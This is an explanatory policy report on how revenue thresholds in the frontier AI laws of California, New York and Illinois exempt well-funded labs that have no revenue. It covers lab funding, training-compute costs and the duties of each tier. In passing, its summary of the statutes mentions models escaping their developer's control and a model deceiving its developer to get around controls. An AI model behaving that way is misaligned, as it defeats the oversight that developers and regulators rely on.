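# How Firm-Size Tests in AI Law Treat Frontier Labs That Have No Revenue

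## Why do AI laws measure the size of a company?

A size test uses a firm's revenue, number of staff, market value, capital raised or spending to determine whether a law, or the stricter part of it, applies to that firm. Labour and banking laws have long relied on such tests. Legislators have recently added them to laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems.

In September 2025, California passed SB 53, the first American state law on frontier AI. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) explains that the law addresses catastrophic risk, roughly the risk of an AI-related incident that kills or seriously injures more than fifty people or does more than a billion dollars of damage. Developers that count as large must publish a plan for managing that risk, follow it, and report to the state on dangers from models they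 use only in-house. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws. All three states reserve the heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

Some AI labs, though, raise billions of dollars from investors and start training large models while they still sell little or nothing. These pre-revenue frontier labs count as small under a revenue test.

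### How a lab can be rich without sales

A company can get money by selling products or by selling shares in itself. Investors buy shares in the hope of profits that may arrive years later, and they will fund a company with no customers if they think well enough of its people and plans. AI labs rely heavily on selling shares because they have to pay for chips, electricity and researchers before they have a model to sell.

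Larkspur is an invented lab. In its first year, investors pay $2 billion for a fifth of its shares. That price values the whole company at $10 billion including the new money (its "post-money" valuation) and $8 billion without it (its "pre-money" valuation). A year later, other investors pay $3 billion for a tenth of the company, which raises the post-money valuation to $30 billion. By then Larkspur employs 90 people. It has spent $300 million in its first year and $1.2 billion in its second, mostly on rented computing, and its only income is $4 million from a pilot customer.

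| Measure | What it counts | Larkspur, end of second year |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Money from sales over a year, before costs come off | $4 million |
| Headcount | People on the staff | 90 |
| Valuation | The price of the whole company implied by the latest share sale | $30 billion |
| Capital raised | Everything investors have paid in since the start | $5 billion |
| Spending | Money paid out over a year | $1.2 billion |

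Larkspur's valuation is 7,500 times its revenue. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. Revenue and spending are amounts per year. Capital raised is a running total that doesn't fall as the lab spends the money; Larkspur has raised $5 billion and has about $3.5 billion left. Valuation is the price investors put on the company, and Larkspur never had $30 billion to spend. If investors lost their enthusiasm, the valuation could halve in a week even if the lab kept all its chips and researchers.

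For a law about dangerous models, Larkspur's ability to pay for frontier development matters more than its revenue. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the cost of producing frontier systems at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Larkspur can pay that, although its revenue is less than one percent of the $500 million threshold.

### Sparing small firms and finding dangerous ones

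Legislators may use size tests for two reasons. They may want to exempt firms that cannot afford to comply, since a reporting duty that a large company can easily afford can put a small one out of business. They may also want to direct officials towards the firms that could do the most harm, using size as a proxy for that potential.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at the request of Governor Gavin Newsom, gives American examples of size tests that spare small firms and of one that identifies danger. Businesses with under $500,000 in annual gross revenue fall below a coverage threshold in the Fair Labor Standards Act and so escape its record-keeping duties. Firms with ten or fewer employees are partly exempt from keeping logs of workplace injuries. The test for danger applies to banks with $250 billion or more in assets, which the Federal Reserve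 scrutinizes more heavily because they are "systemically important".

The banking rule makes sense because the more assets a bank has, the more widely its failure spreads, which is what regulators fear. An AI developer's sales are much less closely tied to the harm its models could do. The two are still somewhat related, because widely used systems usually earn money and, as Ball and Ramakrishnan point out, a system that hundreds of millions of people and firms rely on can do wide damage when it fails or someone attacks it. But the catastrophes that SB 53 lists are help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks without human oversight, and models that escape their developer's control. Those depend first on what a model is able to do, and a model can have these abilities before anyone pays to use it.

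The Californian statute combines both aims in one finding. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in an online archive of AI laws, the finding is that legislation should track the most advanced systems while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". This wording assumes that smaller companies are behind the frontier and overlooks any that are at it. A later finding acknowledges that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risk in the future, but leaves that to further legislation. The statute also tells California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, so that "large frontier developer" continues to cover "well-resourced" developers. Revenue therefore serves as a proxy for a company's resources, which are harder to measure.

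Revenue is a tolerable test for sparing financially weak firms. A company with $500 million in sales can pay for a compliance team, and most companies with almost no sales would struggle to. Accountants already calculate the figure. The test will misclassify some firms, such as one with large sales that loses money on each sale, but a few such errors are acceptable in a rule meant to spare weak firms.

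A revenue test works badly for a lab like Larkspur. Suppose compliance took ten people at $300,000 a year each. The $3 million bill would equal three quarters of Larkspur's annual revenue but only a quarter of one percent of its annual spending. Larkspur can afford to comply, and it has the money to build the kind of model the law is about. Companies with low revenue usually have few resources, and companies with few resources usually build modest models. But a lab funded by investors can have large resources despite low revenue, so its low revenue doesn't show that its models pose little danger.

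Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025) discuss size limits in the EU's AI Act in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*. They accept that a legislator may limit duties by the size of the provider, whether to spare small and medium-sized enterprises, to draw a clear line, or to focus enforcement on the most likely sources of trouble. But they insist that such limits are policy choices and do not show that exempt firms are incapable of causing serious risk.

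### False negatives and false positives

Any threshold will misclassify some firms. It can miss a capable developer (a false negative) or catch a firm that poses no relevant risk (a false positive). Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use the terms in much this way in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for independent inspection of AI developers, and observe that people disagree about which error is more tolerable. A false positive can lead a startup to drop a product because the paperwork is too burdensome, while a false negative means a dangerous developer gets less scrutiny than it should.

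A revenue test would wrongly leave out Larkspur. It would also wrongly cover a supermarket chain with $40 billion in sales and a small team trying out AI for stock control. *The California Report* expected general measures of company size to make both kinds of error. They may miss small developers of influential models, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, and they may cover large firms in other industries that are only exploring AI, because company-wide figures do not separate AI work from the rest. The report added in 2025 that even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI could look relatively small by a conventional measure such as headcount.

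Changing the revenue threshold does not fix this. To cover Larkspur on revenue alone, a legislator would have to lower the threshold below $4 million, which would also cover a vast number of ordinary businesses. Raising it to exempt the supermarket would exempt real AI developers well before it reached $40 billion. No threshold would sort these firms correctly, because revenue is the wrong thing to measure. Brundage and colleagues suggest a partial remedy: giving technically knowledgeable regulators the power to grant quick exemptions. This would help the supermarket but would not bring Larkspur under the law, since an exemption only applies to a firm that the test already covers.

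Laws use proxies for danger mostly because nobody can yet measure it reliably, especially before a model exists. Proxies are also easier to administer and explain, as Brundage and colleagues note, and they let a company know in advance where it stands. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology is to weigh similar points in its yearly review: whether a developer can tell before training begins that the law will cover it, how complicated the check is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Revenue does fairly well on these criteria, which partly explains its appeal.

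Proxies can become outdated. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* (Institute for Law & AI, 2024) gives the example of American export controls in the 1990s, which defined a supercomputer by how many millions of operations it could perform each second. Ordinary computers soon reached that threshold, the government had to raise it repeatedly, and the measure eventually became useless.

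### Tests on the model and tests on the firm

Many AI laws set a threshold for the model instead of, or as well as, one for the company's revenue or headcount. The usual measure is training compute, the total number of arithmetic steps used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The three American state laws set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold a tenth as high, 10^25, for presuming that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities".

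Compute is also a proxy, and the Institute for Law & AI calls it a proxy for a proxy, because more compute has tended to produce more capable models, and more capable models can do more harm. But a developer can estimate compute before training starts. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that regulators have also been able to track which companies were scaling up, because doing so takes large amounts of scarce chips and energy. In the early debate over compute thresholds, the policy researchers Toner and Fist pointed out that the most compute-intensive models cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so a high enough threshold would exempt smaller developers without measuring the company's size.

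The model test produces false negatives of its own. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, though its training compute was almost certainly below 10^26 operations. They also argue that some dangers are not tied to any single model. For instance, a lab might guard a valuable algorithm poorly or fail to vet a new employee who turns out to be a saboteur. For these reasons, they argue that the law should apply to firms.

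*The California Report* advises against generic tests on the developer, but it disagrees with Ball and Ramakrishnan less than it may seem to. The report objects to customary business measures that ignore how the AI industry works, and the firm test they sketch uses spending on AI research and development, not sales. Neither source gives much support to revenue as a sign of danger. The report does allow that a revenue or headcount test may suit a law meant to shelter startups, since it holds that a threshold should match the law's purpose.

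A law can also combine tests, covering models that meet any one of them or only models that meet all of them. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, tried both approaches. A May 2024 version covered any model that was trained with more than 10^26 operations or that could be expected to perform as well as one that was. The Institute for Law & AI explains that the performance test was meant to include capable models that needed little compute. The final version mainly covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. According to the Institute, the cost requirement was meant to exclude cheap models as the price of computing fell.

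Singer and Phillips-Robins note that most of SB 53's requirements apply only to developers that pass both the compute test and the revenue test. Requiring both reduces false positives. The supermarket, for example, passes the revenue test but fails the compute test, so those requirements don't apply to it. But requiring both also exempts from the heavier duties any developer that either test would miss on its own. If Larkspur trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, it passes the compute test but fails the revenue test, so it has only a lighter set of obligations.

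In a law with both a compute test and a revenue test, the compute test already excludes nearly every firm that a legislator would want to spare. The revenue test then applies only to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. According to the Institute for Law & AI, a training run of that size cost more than $100 million in 2024. A safety report is unlikely to bankrupt a firm that can spend that much, so the case for exempting firms with low revenue is weak while training stays that expensive. The case gets stronger as computing becomes cheaper and firms with less money begin to cross the compute threshold.

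## Who are the pre-revenue labs, and can they afford frontier training?

Several real companies resemble Larkspur. The best known are Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and Reflection AI, and during 2026 investors put a billion dollars or more into at least three newer ones. All of them are private and publish no accounts, so outsiders learn about their finances from press reports, databases and remarks by investors. Below, a figure counts as confirmed if the company or one of its investors announced it, as reported if it comes only from the press or a database, and as unknown otherwise.

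### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, formerly chief scientist of OpenAI, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Gross, who had led AI projects at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI. Gross left a year later, and Sutskever now runs the company from offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv. According to 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026), a Chinese-language history of the lab, SSI announced a first round of $1 billion in September 2024, at a valuation of $5 billion. It announced no further round for almost two years, but the press reported in March 2025 that it had raised another $2 billion. 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), also in Chinese, gives the valuation in that round as $32 billion, more than six times the valuation about six months earlier, although SSI still had no product.

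In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia bought a stake in SSI. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that SSI called the investment "substantial" and that neither company disclosed the amount. Bloomberg and the *Financial Times* put it at $5 billion. SSI said the money would let it increase its computing power tenfold within a year.

The published figures are consistent with SSI having raised anywhere from $3 billion to $12 billion. Its two earlier rounds total $3 billion, but the financial database PitchBook showed that it had raised $7 billion before Nvidia's investment, according to 智东西. Either SSI raised $4 billion without announcing it or PitchBook is wrong. Adding Nvidia's reported $5 billion to PitchBook's figure would bring the total to $12 billion. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) also gives $7 billion, but does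 not make clear whether that includes Nvidia's money.

Estimates of SSI's staff size differ too. In July 2026, 33 people on LinkedIn listed SSI as their employer, while Globes counted more than 50 employees a month later. SSI has no revenue or product, and it does not plan to sell anything soon. In August 2026, one of its investors, Gavin Baker of the fund Atreides, said a first model was days away. No public release seems to have followed.

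### Thinking Machines Lab

Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, started Thinking Machines Lab in early 2025. In July 2025 she confirmed that it had raised $2 billion. *Thinking Machines Lab以400亿美元估值融资50亿美元*, a machine-written Chinese news item from DoNews, gives the valuation for that round as above $10 billion. In March 2026 Nvidia made what Thinking Machines Lab (2026) called "a significant investment", of undisclosed size.

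Early figures for the lab's next round proved unreliable. In September 2026, The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* first reported a round of $1 billion or more, at a valuation of at least $40 billion before the new money. The outlet then revised the amount to between $5 billion and $6 billion, about half of it from Nvidia. Most other outlets had already copied the lower figure and did not correct it, as Dina (2026) points out in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*. The information came from the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, which had been briefing its own investors. Two months later, Стаценко's Russian-language report *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* described the round as still in preparation, at $5 billion on a valuation of $40 billion. It adds that a third of the team had left, some of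 them for Meta. The $5 billion should therefore not yet count as capital raised.

Unlike SSI, Thinking Machines sells a service, Tinker, which it has run since October 2025. Customers use Tinker to adapt existing AI models to their own data, and the lab supplies the chips. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes enterprise customers, price cuts and a catalogue that has grown from 14 models to more than 30, most of them from other developers.

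The lab also trains its own models. It released the first, Inkling, in July 2026 with open weights, meaning anyone can download the numbers that make up the trained model and run it. Inkling-Small followed two weeks later. On 5 November the lab launched Inkling 2 Small, at first only through Tinker, and planned to publish the weights the following week, after outside safety testing. Inkling 2 Mini, which fits on a laptop, came out on 20 November.

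Thinking Machines is no longer strictly "pre-revenue", because it has had paying customers for more than a year. It may still have little income, but outsiders can't check because the lab has published no revenue figure. Its model releases don't show how much it earns either, since people can use an open-weight model without paying its developer. "Low-revenue" is probably the safer label, though this is an inference from how new the business is.

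### Reflection AI and the newer labs

Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, two former Google DeepMind researchers, founded Reflection AI in 2024. The company began with coding agents and later set out to build open-weight frontier models in the United States, in response to Chinese developers such as DeepSeek. In October 2025 it announced a $2 billion funding round. Press reports put its valuation at $8 billion and its staff at about 60. Those two figures are about a year old and may be well out of date, but the company has raised at least $2 billion in total.

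AMI Labs, the European case, is a Paris lab that Yann LeCun founded after leaving Meta, where he was chief AI scientist. In March 2026 it announced about $1 billion of funding at a pre-money valuation of $3.5 billion. The lab works on "world models", which learn to predict how physical surroundings will change. LeCun considers them a better route to intelligence than language models.

Flapping Airplanes, an American lab dating from late 2025, wants to train AI with less data and computing power. According to Stanciuc's *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (2026), it raised $1 billion in October 2026 at a $6 billion valuation, four times its January valuation.

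The most recent of these labs is Discovery Loop, which Jeff Dean, until recently Google's chief scientist, founded with other senior people from Google. In December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that it had hired 43 people and raised $1.2 billion in its seed round, the first sale of shares to outside investors. AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*, a running digest of AI news, summarizes that report and says the company aims to speed up scientific progress with AI.

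| Lab | Founded | Funding rounds | Staff | Revenue | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | Sept. 2024: $1 billion (confirmed) at $5 billion (reported). March 2025: $2 billion at $32 billion (reported). July 2026: Nvidia stake (confirmed) of $5 billion (reported) | 33 to more than 50 (reported) | None (reported) | Nothing |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Early 2025 | 2025: $2 billion (confirmed) at more than $10 billion (reported). March 2026: Nvidia stake (confirmed), amount unknown. Nov. 2026: seeking $5 billion at $40 billion pre-money (reported) | Unknown; a third had left by Nov. 2026 (reported) | Some, from Tinker (confirmed); amount unknown | Tinker; four Inkling models |
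| Reflection AI | 2024 | Oct. 2025: $2 billion (confirmed) at $8 billion (reported) | About 60 in Oct. 2025 (reported) | Unknown | Coding agent in 2025; later releases not covered here |
| AMI Labs | Around the end of 2025 | March 2026: about $1 billion at $3.5 billion pre-money (confirmed) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Flapping Airplanes | Late 2025 | Oct. 2026: $1 billion at $6 billion (reported) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
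| Discovery Loop | 2026 | Dec. 2026: $1.2 billion (reported), valuation unknown | 43 (reported) | Unknown | Unknown |

Every lab in the table has raised about $1 billion or more. That is a lot for companies with a few dozen employees, but the leading labs have raised far more. *The AI 100* (2026), a ranking of private AI companies by Newcomer and Bessemer Venture Partners, puts the total at $126.8 billion for Anthropic and $186.4 billion for OpenAI. Even by the most generous count, SSI has raised less than a tenth of Anthropic's total.

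### The price of 10^26 operations

The cost of a training run at the American states' compute threshold can be calculated from a chip's speed, the share of that speed that training uses, and the chip's rental price.

GPU-hours = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilization × 3,600)

Cost = GPU-hours × hourly price

A GPU-hour is one AI chip (a graphics processing unit) running for one hour, or 3,600 seconds. Utilization is the share of the chip's peak speed that goes into useful work. It stays well below 100 percent because thousands of chips working on one model spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other.

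A training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $139 million on Nvidia's H100, the standard training chip of 2023 and 2024, at $2 per GPU-hour. The H100's peak is about 10^15 operations a second at the usual sixteen-bit precision. At 40 percent utilization, it does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so the run would take 2.5 × 10^11 GPU-seconds, or 69 million GPU-hours.

Labs now have chips faster than the H100. *Introducing Inkling-Small* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026) reports that the lab trained the model on Nvidia's GB300 systems. A GB300 chip peaks at about 2.5 × 10^15 sixteen-bit operations a second, two and a half times the H100's speed. At the same utilization, it cuts the job to 28 million GPU-hours.

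The newer chip's price is harder to estimate because rental rates depend on contract length and order size. Rates also change quickly. In early December 2026, AIAIAI.FYI relayed a report from The Information that they were falling as server sellers sold off their stock. The table assumes $3 to $5 an hour.

| Chip | Utilization | GPU-hours | Price per hour | Cost of 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
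| H100 | 40% | 69 million | $2 | $139 million |
| GB300 | 40% | 28 million | $3 | $83 million |
| GB300 | 40% | 28 million | $5 | $139 million |
| GB300 | 30% | 37 million | $3 | $111 million |
| GB300 | 30% | 37 million | $5 | $185 million |

The final training run costs between $80 million and $190 million, which agrees fairly well with the Institute for Law & AI's figure of more than $100 million for 2024. The newer chip saves money only if it rents for less than two and a half times the price of the older one, so at $5 an hour against $2, the run costs the same on either chip.

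Training with lower-precision numbers could bring the price down further. Chips do about twice as many operations a second with eight-bit numbers as with sixteen-bit ones, and more still with four-bit ones. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) reports that the lab trained most of that model's weights in a four-bit format. SB 53 counts operations regardless of precision, so a lab that trains this way can reach 10^26 operations for much less money.

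A lab also has to get the chips. To finish training in 90 days, it would need about 13,000 GB300s or 32,000 H100s running continuously at 40 percent utilization. Nvidia's investments in SSI and Thinking Machines make this easier because both labs get access to its newest systems as part of the deal. Some of the money also goes straight back to Nvidia. Globes expects SSI to repay Nvidia's investment by buying its processors.

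### What the sum leaves out

Developing a frontier model costs more than renting chips for a three-month training run. Researchers first run many smaller experiments to choose a design, and some large runs fail and have to start again. After the main run, developers usually train the model further by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that worked. The lab also has to buy or produce data, test the model and pay its staff.

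Staff pay alone can rival the cost of the training run. If each of SSI's roughly 50 employees cost $2 million a year, a plausible assumption for researchers whom Meta and OpenAI would like to hire, the annual bill would be $100 million.

No single multiplier fits every lab, because the share that goes to experiments and failures varies too much. If, for illustration, they bring the computing bill to five times the cost of the final run, the total is $400 million to $950 million. A year or two of salaries raises it to roughly $0.5 billion to $1.1 billion.

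SSI could pay that several times over if PitchBook's $7 billion figure is right. Reflection and Thinking Machines could each pay it from their 2025 rounds alone, although both have presumably spent part of that money by now. For AMI Labs, Flapping Airplanes and Discovery Loop, one such project could use anywhere from half to nearly all of what they have raised. They could probably still do it, but they would be risking the company on one model.

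Keeping up with the leaders is harder than crossing the legal threshold, because the threshold is fixed while the largest training runs keep growing. At the prices above, a run of 10^27 operations would cost $0.8 billion to $1.9 billion, not counting experiments. SSI might be able to afford one, and so might Thinking Machines if its new round closes. The three smallest labs would need to raise more money first.

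### Has any of them passed 10^26?

None of these labs is publicly known to have trained a frontier model. Most disclose so little that this is weak evidence that they haven't, but Thinking Machines has published enough for a rough check.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) gives the two figures needed. The model has 975 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, but it is a "mixture of experts", which uses only some of them for any given piece of text. For Inkling the active share is 41 billion. The lab trained it on 45 trillion tokens, the small chunks into which developers cut text, images and sound. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token: two to produce a prediction and four to work out how each parameter should change. The estimate is therefore

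6 × (41 × 10^9) × (45 × 10^12) ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 operations,

or about a ninth of the American threshold. It is just above the EU's threshold of 10^25. At the prices in the table above, this much computing costs between $9 million and $21 million. The estimate leaves out reinforcement learning, which SB 53 counts towards the total, but that stage would have had to use eight times as much computing as the main run to take Inkling past 10^26.

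Inkling 2 Small is even less likely to have crossed the threshold of 10^26 operations. It has 17 billion active parameters, so its main training run would have needed about 980 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, nearly 22 times as many as Inkling's run used. According to DoNews, Inkling 2 Small's reinforcement learning lasted nine days. Performing 10^26 operations in that time would take almost 130,000 GB300 chips at 40 percent utilization.

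On at least one task, a lab can come close to the leaders with a model that very probably stays below the compute threshold. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) includes a test in which models had ten hours to speed up 69 pieces of code for AI chips. Inkling 2 Small solved 54 on average, compared with 60 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 63 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The lab may have larger models than the ones it has released. Constantin (2026), in *Inkling 2 Mini runs on a laptop and built a flight sim*, reports that the lab trained its laptop model partly on a trillion tokens from "a larger internal Inkling model" and does not give that model's size. It could be a model the public already knows about or a larger one.

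SSI's training compute can't be calculated because the company has published no models or research. When it announced Nvidia's investment, it wrote that "we reached the point where our research is worth scaling", which suggests that it had not yet attempted a very large training run by the summer of 2026. Dina treats that sentence as the important one in the announcement. If SSI's computing power does grow tenfold by July 2027, a training run above 10^26 operations would be an obvious use for it.

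SSI may also not need a frontier-scale training run. People who follow the company believe that its first model keeps learning after training, by updating its own weights as it reads, and Globes suggests that such a method would make language models more efficient and reduce the advantage of scale. This is still rumour, but Flapping Airplanes has raised $1 billion with the stated aim of getting more from less computing, so investors evidently think the idea has a chance. If either lab succeeds, it could build a highly capable model while staying under both the compute and revenue thresholds.

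## How does the $500 million revenue test treat these labs?

Under the frontier AI laws of three American states, a pre-revenue lab becomes a frontier developer when it starts a large enough training run. It is also a large frontier developer, the class with most of the duties, only if its revenue in the previous year exceeded $500 million. None of the labs described above is publicly known to have started such a run.

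The three laws share one definition, almost word for word. It first appeared in California's SB 53. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* then rewrote the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act to match. The Illinois General Assembly used the same wording in SB 315, now the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

### What counts towards the threshold

A company becomes a frontier developer when it trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the main training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. In California and New York, a company only has to intend to pass 10^26, so the law applies from the first day of the run, even if the lab never finishes or releases the model.

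A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in "annual gross revenues" in the preceding calendar year. None of the three laws defines gross revenues or limits them to income from AI. The supermarket chain with $40 billion in sales would therefore become a large frontier developer as soon as it began a frontier training run, even if its AI team were small.

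Money from investors does not count as revenue, but a regulator might argue that the interest a lab earns on it belongs in gross revenues. Counting interest would probably not change the result for the labs discussed here. If SSI had raised $12 billion, the highest total consistent with the published figures, and kept all of it on deposit at 4 percent, it would earn $480 million a year, which is still below the $500 million threshold.

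An affiliate is a person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner. If one person controlled both Larkspur and the supermarket chain, Larkspur would count as large despite its $4 million in sales. A new lab inside Google or Meta would also count as large if it had begun a frontier run. Venture investors don't usually control the companies they back, so the investors' revenue usually isn't counted. Nvidia has stakes in SSI and Thinking Machines and sales far above $500 million, so either lab would exceed the revenue threshold if Nvidia's stake gave it control. Nothing published suggests that either stake does, although neither lab has disclosed how large Nvidia's stake is.

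Because the laws use revenue from the preceding calendar year, a frontier developer that grows through its own sales can move into the higher tier only on 1 January. If it takes in $600 million between January and June, it keeps its lighter duties until the new year. A large developer whose sales fall below the threshold likewise keeps that classification until the following January.

### What each tier has to do

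The texts from New York and Illinois, and AGORA's copy of SB 53, divide the duties in much the same way.

| Duty | Who has it | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about a model on release | Every frontier developer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Every frontier developer | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Every frontier developer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
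| Protect whistleblowers | Every frontier developer | Yes | Not in this act | Yes |
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | Large only | Yes | Yes | From 2028 |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments on release | Large only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report to the state on risks from internal use | Large only | Normally every three months | Normally every three months | Normally every three months |
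| Give safety staff an anonymous internal channel | Large only | Yes | Not in this act | Yes |
| Register and share the cost of oversight | Large only | No | Yes | From 2027 |
| Hire an independent auditor every year | Large only | No | No | From 2028 |
| Pay civil penalties for violations | Large only | Up to $1 million each | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million each | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million each |

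The basic facts are the developer's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A lab could fit them on half a page. None of them concerns whether the model can help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. A large developer must also report what it found when it assessed those risks and how much outsiders were involved.

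The penalty sections name only large frontier developers, even for duties that bind all frontier developers. If Larkspur failed to report an incident, it would break the law, but California's attorney general could not seek SB 53's civil penalty. Whistleblower protection is easier to enforce, because an employee in California can ask a court to stop retaliation and can recover legal fees. A prosecutor might also be able to bring a case under a more general law. Still, when a frontier developer falls below the revenue threshold, its compliance with most of the lighter duties depends largely on goodwill and concern for its reputation.

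New York and Illinois will also publish lists of the large developers that have registered, but no state keeps a list of the smaller ones. Officials may not learn that a lab like Larkspur is a frontier developer until it releases a model or reports an incident.

### Labs that keep their models in-house

All three laws define deployment as making a model available to a third party, which excludes a company's own use of it. They also exclude access that a lab gives outsiders mainly to develop or evaluate the model. A lab can therefore train a frontier model, use it in its own research and give it to outside testers without having to issue a transparency report.

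California, New York and Illinois also require large frontier developers to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are confidential and go to the Office of Emergency Services in California, an office within the Department of Financial Services in New York, and the emergency management agency in Illinois. Because the duty applies only to large frontier developers, a lab with no revenue does not have to send them, however capable its in-house model.

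Exempting SSI under the revenue test fits poorly with California's reason for wanting the summaries. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, called them particularly important because "the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment", while transparency reports cover only released models. That reasoning applies most strongly to a company such as SSI, which does not plan to sell anything soon.

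Requiring summaries from every frontier developer would not close the gap on its own. The laws require a summary of "any assessment", so a lab that makes no assessments has nothing to submit. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess and manage risks from internal use, which gives them a reason to make assessments. The framework must also cover how they protect unreleased model weights from theft. Officials would learn little from an exempt lab's summaries unless the framework duty applied to that lab too.

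In California, an exempt lab with an in-house frontier model would still have to report critical safety incidents, avoid false statements about catastrophic risk and follow the whistleblower rules. The ban on false statements has little effect on a company that makes hardly any statements. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of the model counts as an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The only other reportable incidents are actual harm from one of the catastrophes the law lists, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test and in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. If SSI trained a frontier model and a foreign intelligence service copied it without hurting anyone, SSI would not have to tell the state.

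New York's law might not apply to such a lab at all. It covers only frontier models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York State, and SSI's offices are in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv.

### How long a growing lab stays outside

Larkspur had $4 million in revenue in its second year. Suppose that year was 2026, the lab's revenue grows tenfold every year, and it starts a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations in March 2027.

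| Year | Revenue during the year | Revenue that counts (previous year) | Large frontier developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $40 million | $4 million | No |
| 2028 | $400 million | $40 million | No |
| 2029 | $4 billion | $400 million | No |
| 2030 | Does not matter | $4 billion | Yes, from 1 January |

Larkspur spends two years and ten months as a frontier developer before it becomes a large one. If its sales grow smoothly, its 2029 revenue reaches $500 million around the end of April, but it keeps the lighter duties for another eight months because only its 2028 revenue counts. Illinois would give it another 90 days, until 1 April 2030, before it had to start hiring an auditor. AI developers can do a lot in that time. Thinking Machines, for example, took about four months to go from Inkling to the first Inkling 2 model.

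Tenfold annual growth is rare, but it has happened. Dubach, crediting the newsletter Big Technology, reports that Anthropic's revenue rose from zero to $100 million in 2023 and to $1 billion in 2024, then reached a run-rate of $10 billion by the end of 2025. A run-rate is a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve. If the earlier figures are also run-rates, and growth was smooth, a lab on this path would have had total sales in 2024 of

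$100 million × (10 − 1) ÷ ln 10 ≈ $390 million.

If today's definition had applied in 2025, that lab would have stayed in the lighter tier all year while its run-rate climbed from $1 billion to $10 billion. Anthropic's actual figures may differ because real growth isn't perfectly smooth, but the example shows how far a calendar-year test can lag behind a company growing this fast.

If Larkspur's revenue grew more slowly, tripling every year, it would first exceed $500 million in 2031. The lab would then count as large from January 2032, almost five years after its training run began. A lab that sells nothing, such as SSI, could train one frontier model after another with investors' money and remain in the lighter tier as long as no company with large revenue took control of it.

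### How the threshold reached $500 million

SB 53 originally set the threshold for a large developer at $100 million. An earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a stricter bill that would have required audits starting in 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The attorney general could have changed by regulation which developers the law covered.

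Legislators amended the bill shortly before the final votes. By the hearing on 11 September 2025, they had raised the threshold to $500 million, dropped the audits, removed the attorney general's power and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributes all of these changes to "opposition concerns". The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and three other business associations opposed it unless legislators amended it. Anthropic supported it.

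The same amendments created the two tiers. According to the committee, they were meant to put the stricter duties on "better-resourced" developers while keeping basic duties for everyone who trains a frontier model. The analysis does not explain why $500 million in sales marks a well-resourced developer better than $100 million does. For a lab with growing sales, the higher threshold means a longer exemption from the stricter duties. Under the old threshold, Larkspur would have become large a year earlier, in January 2029, on the tenfold path above, and two years earlier on the threefold path. The change made no difference to labs with no sales, which are below both thresholds.

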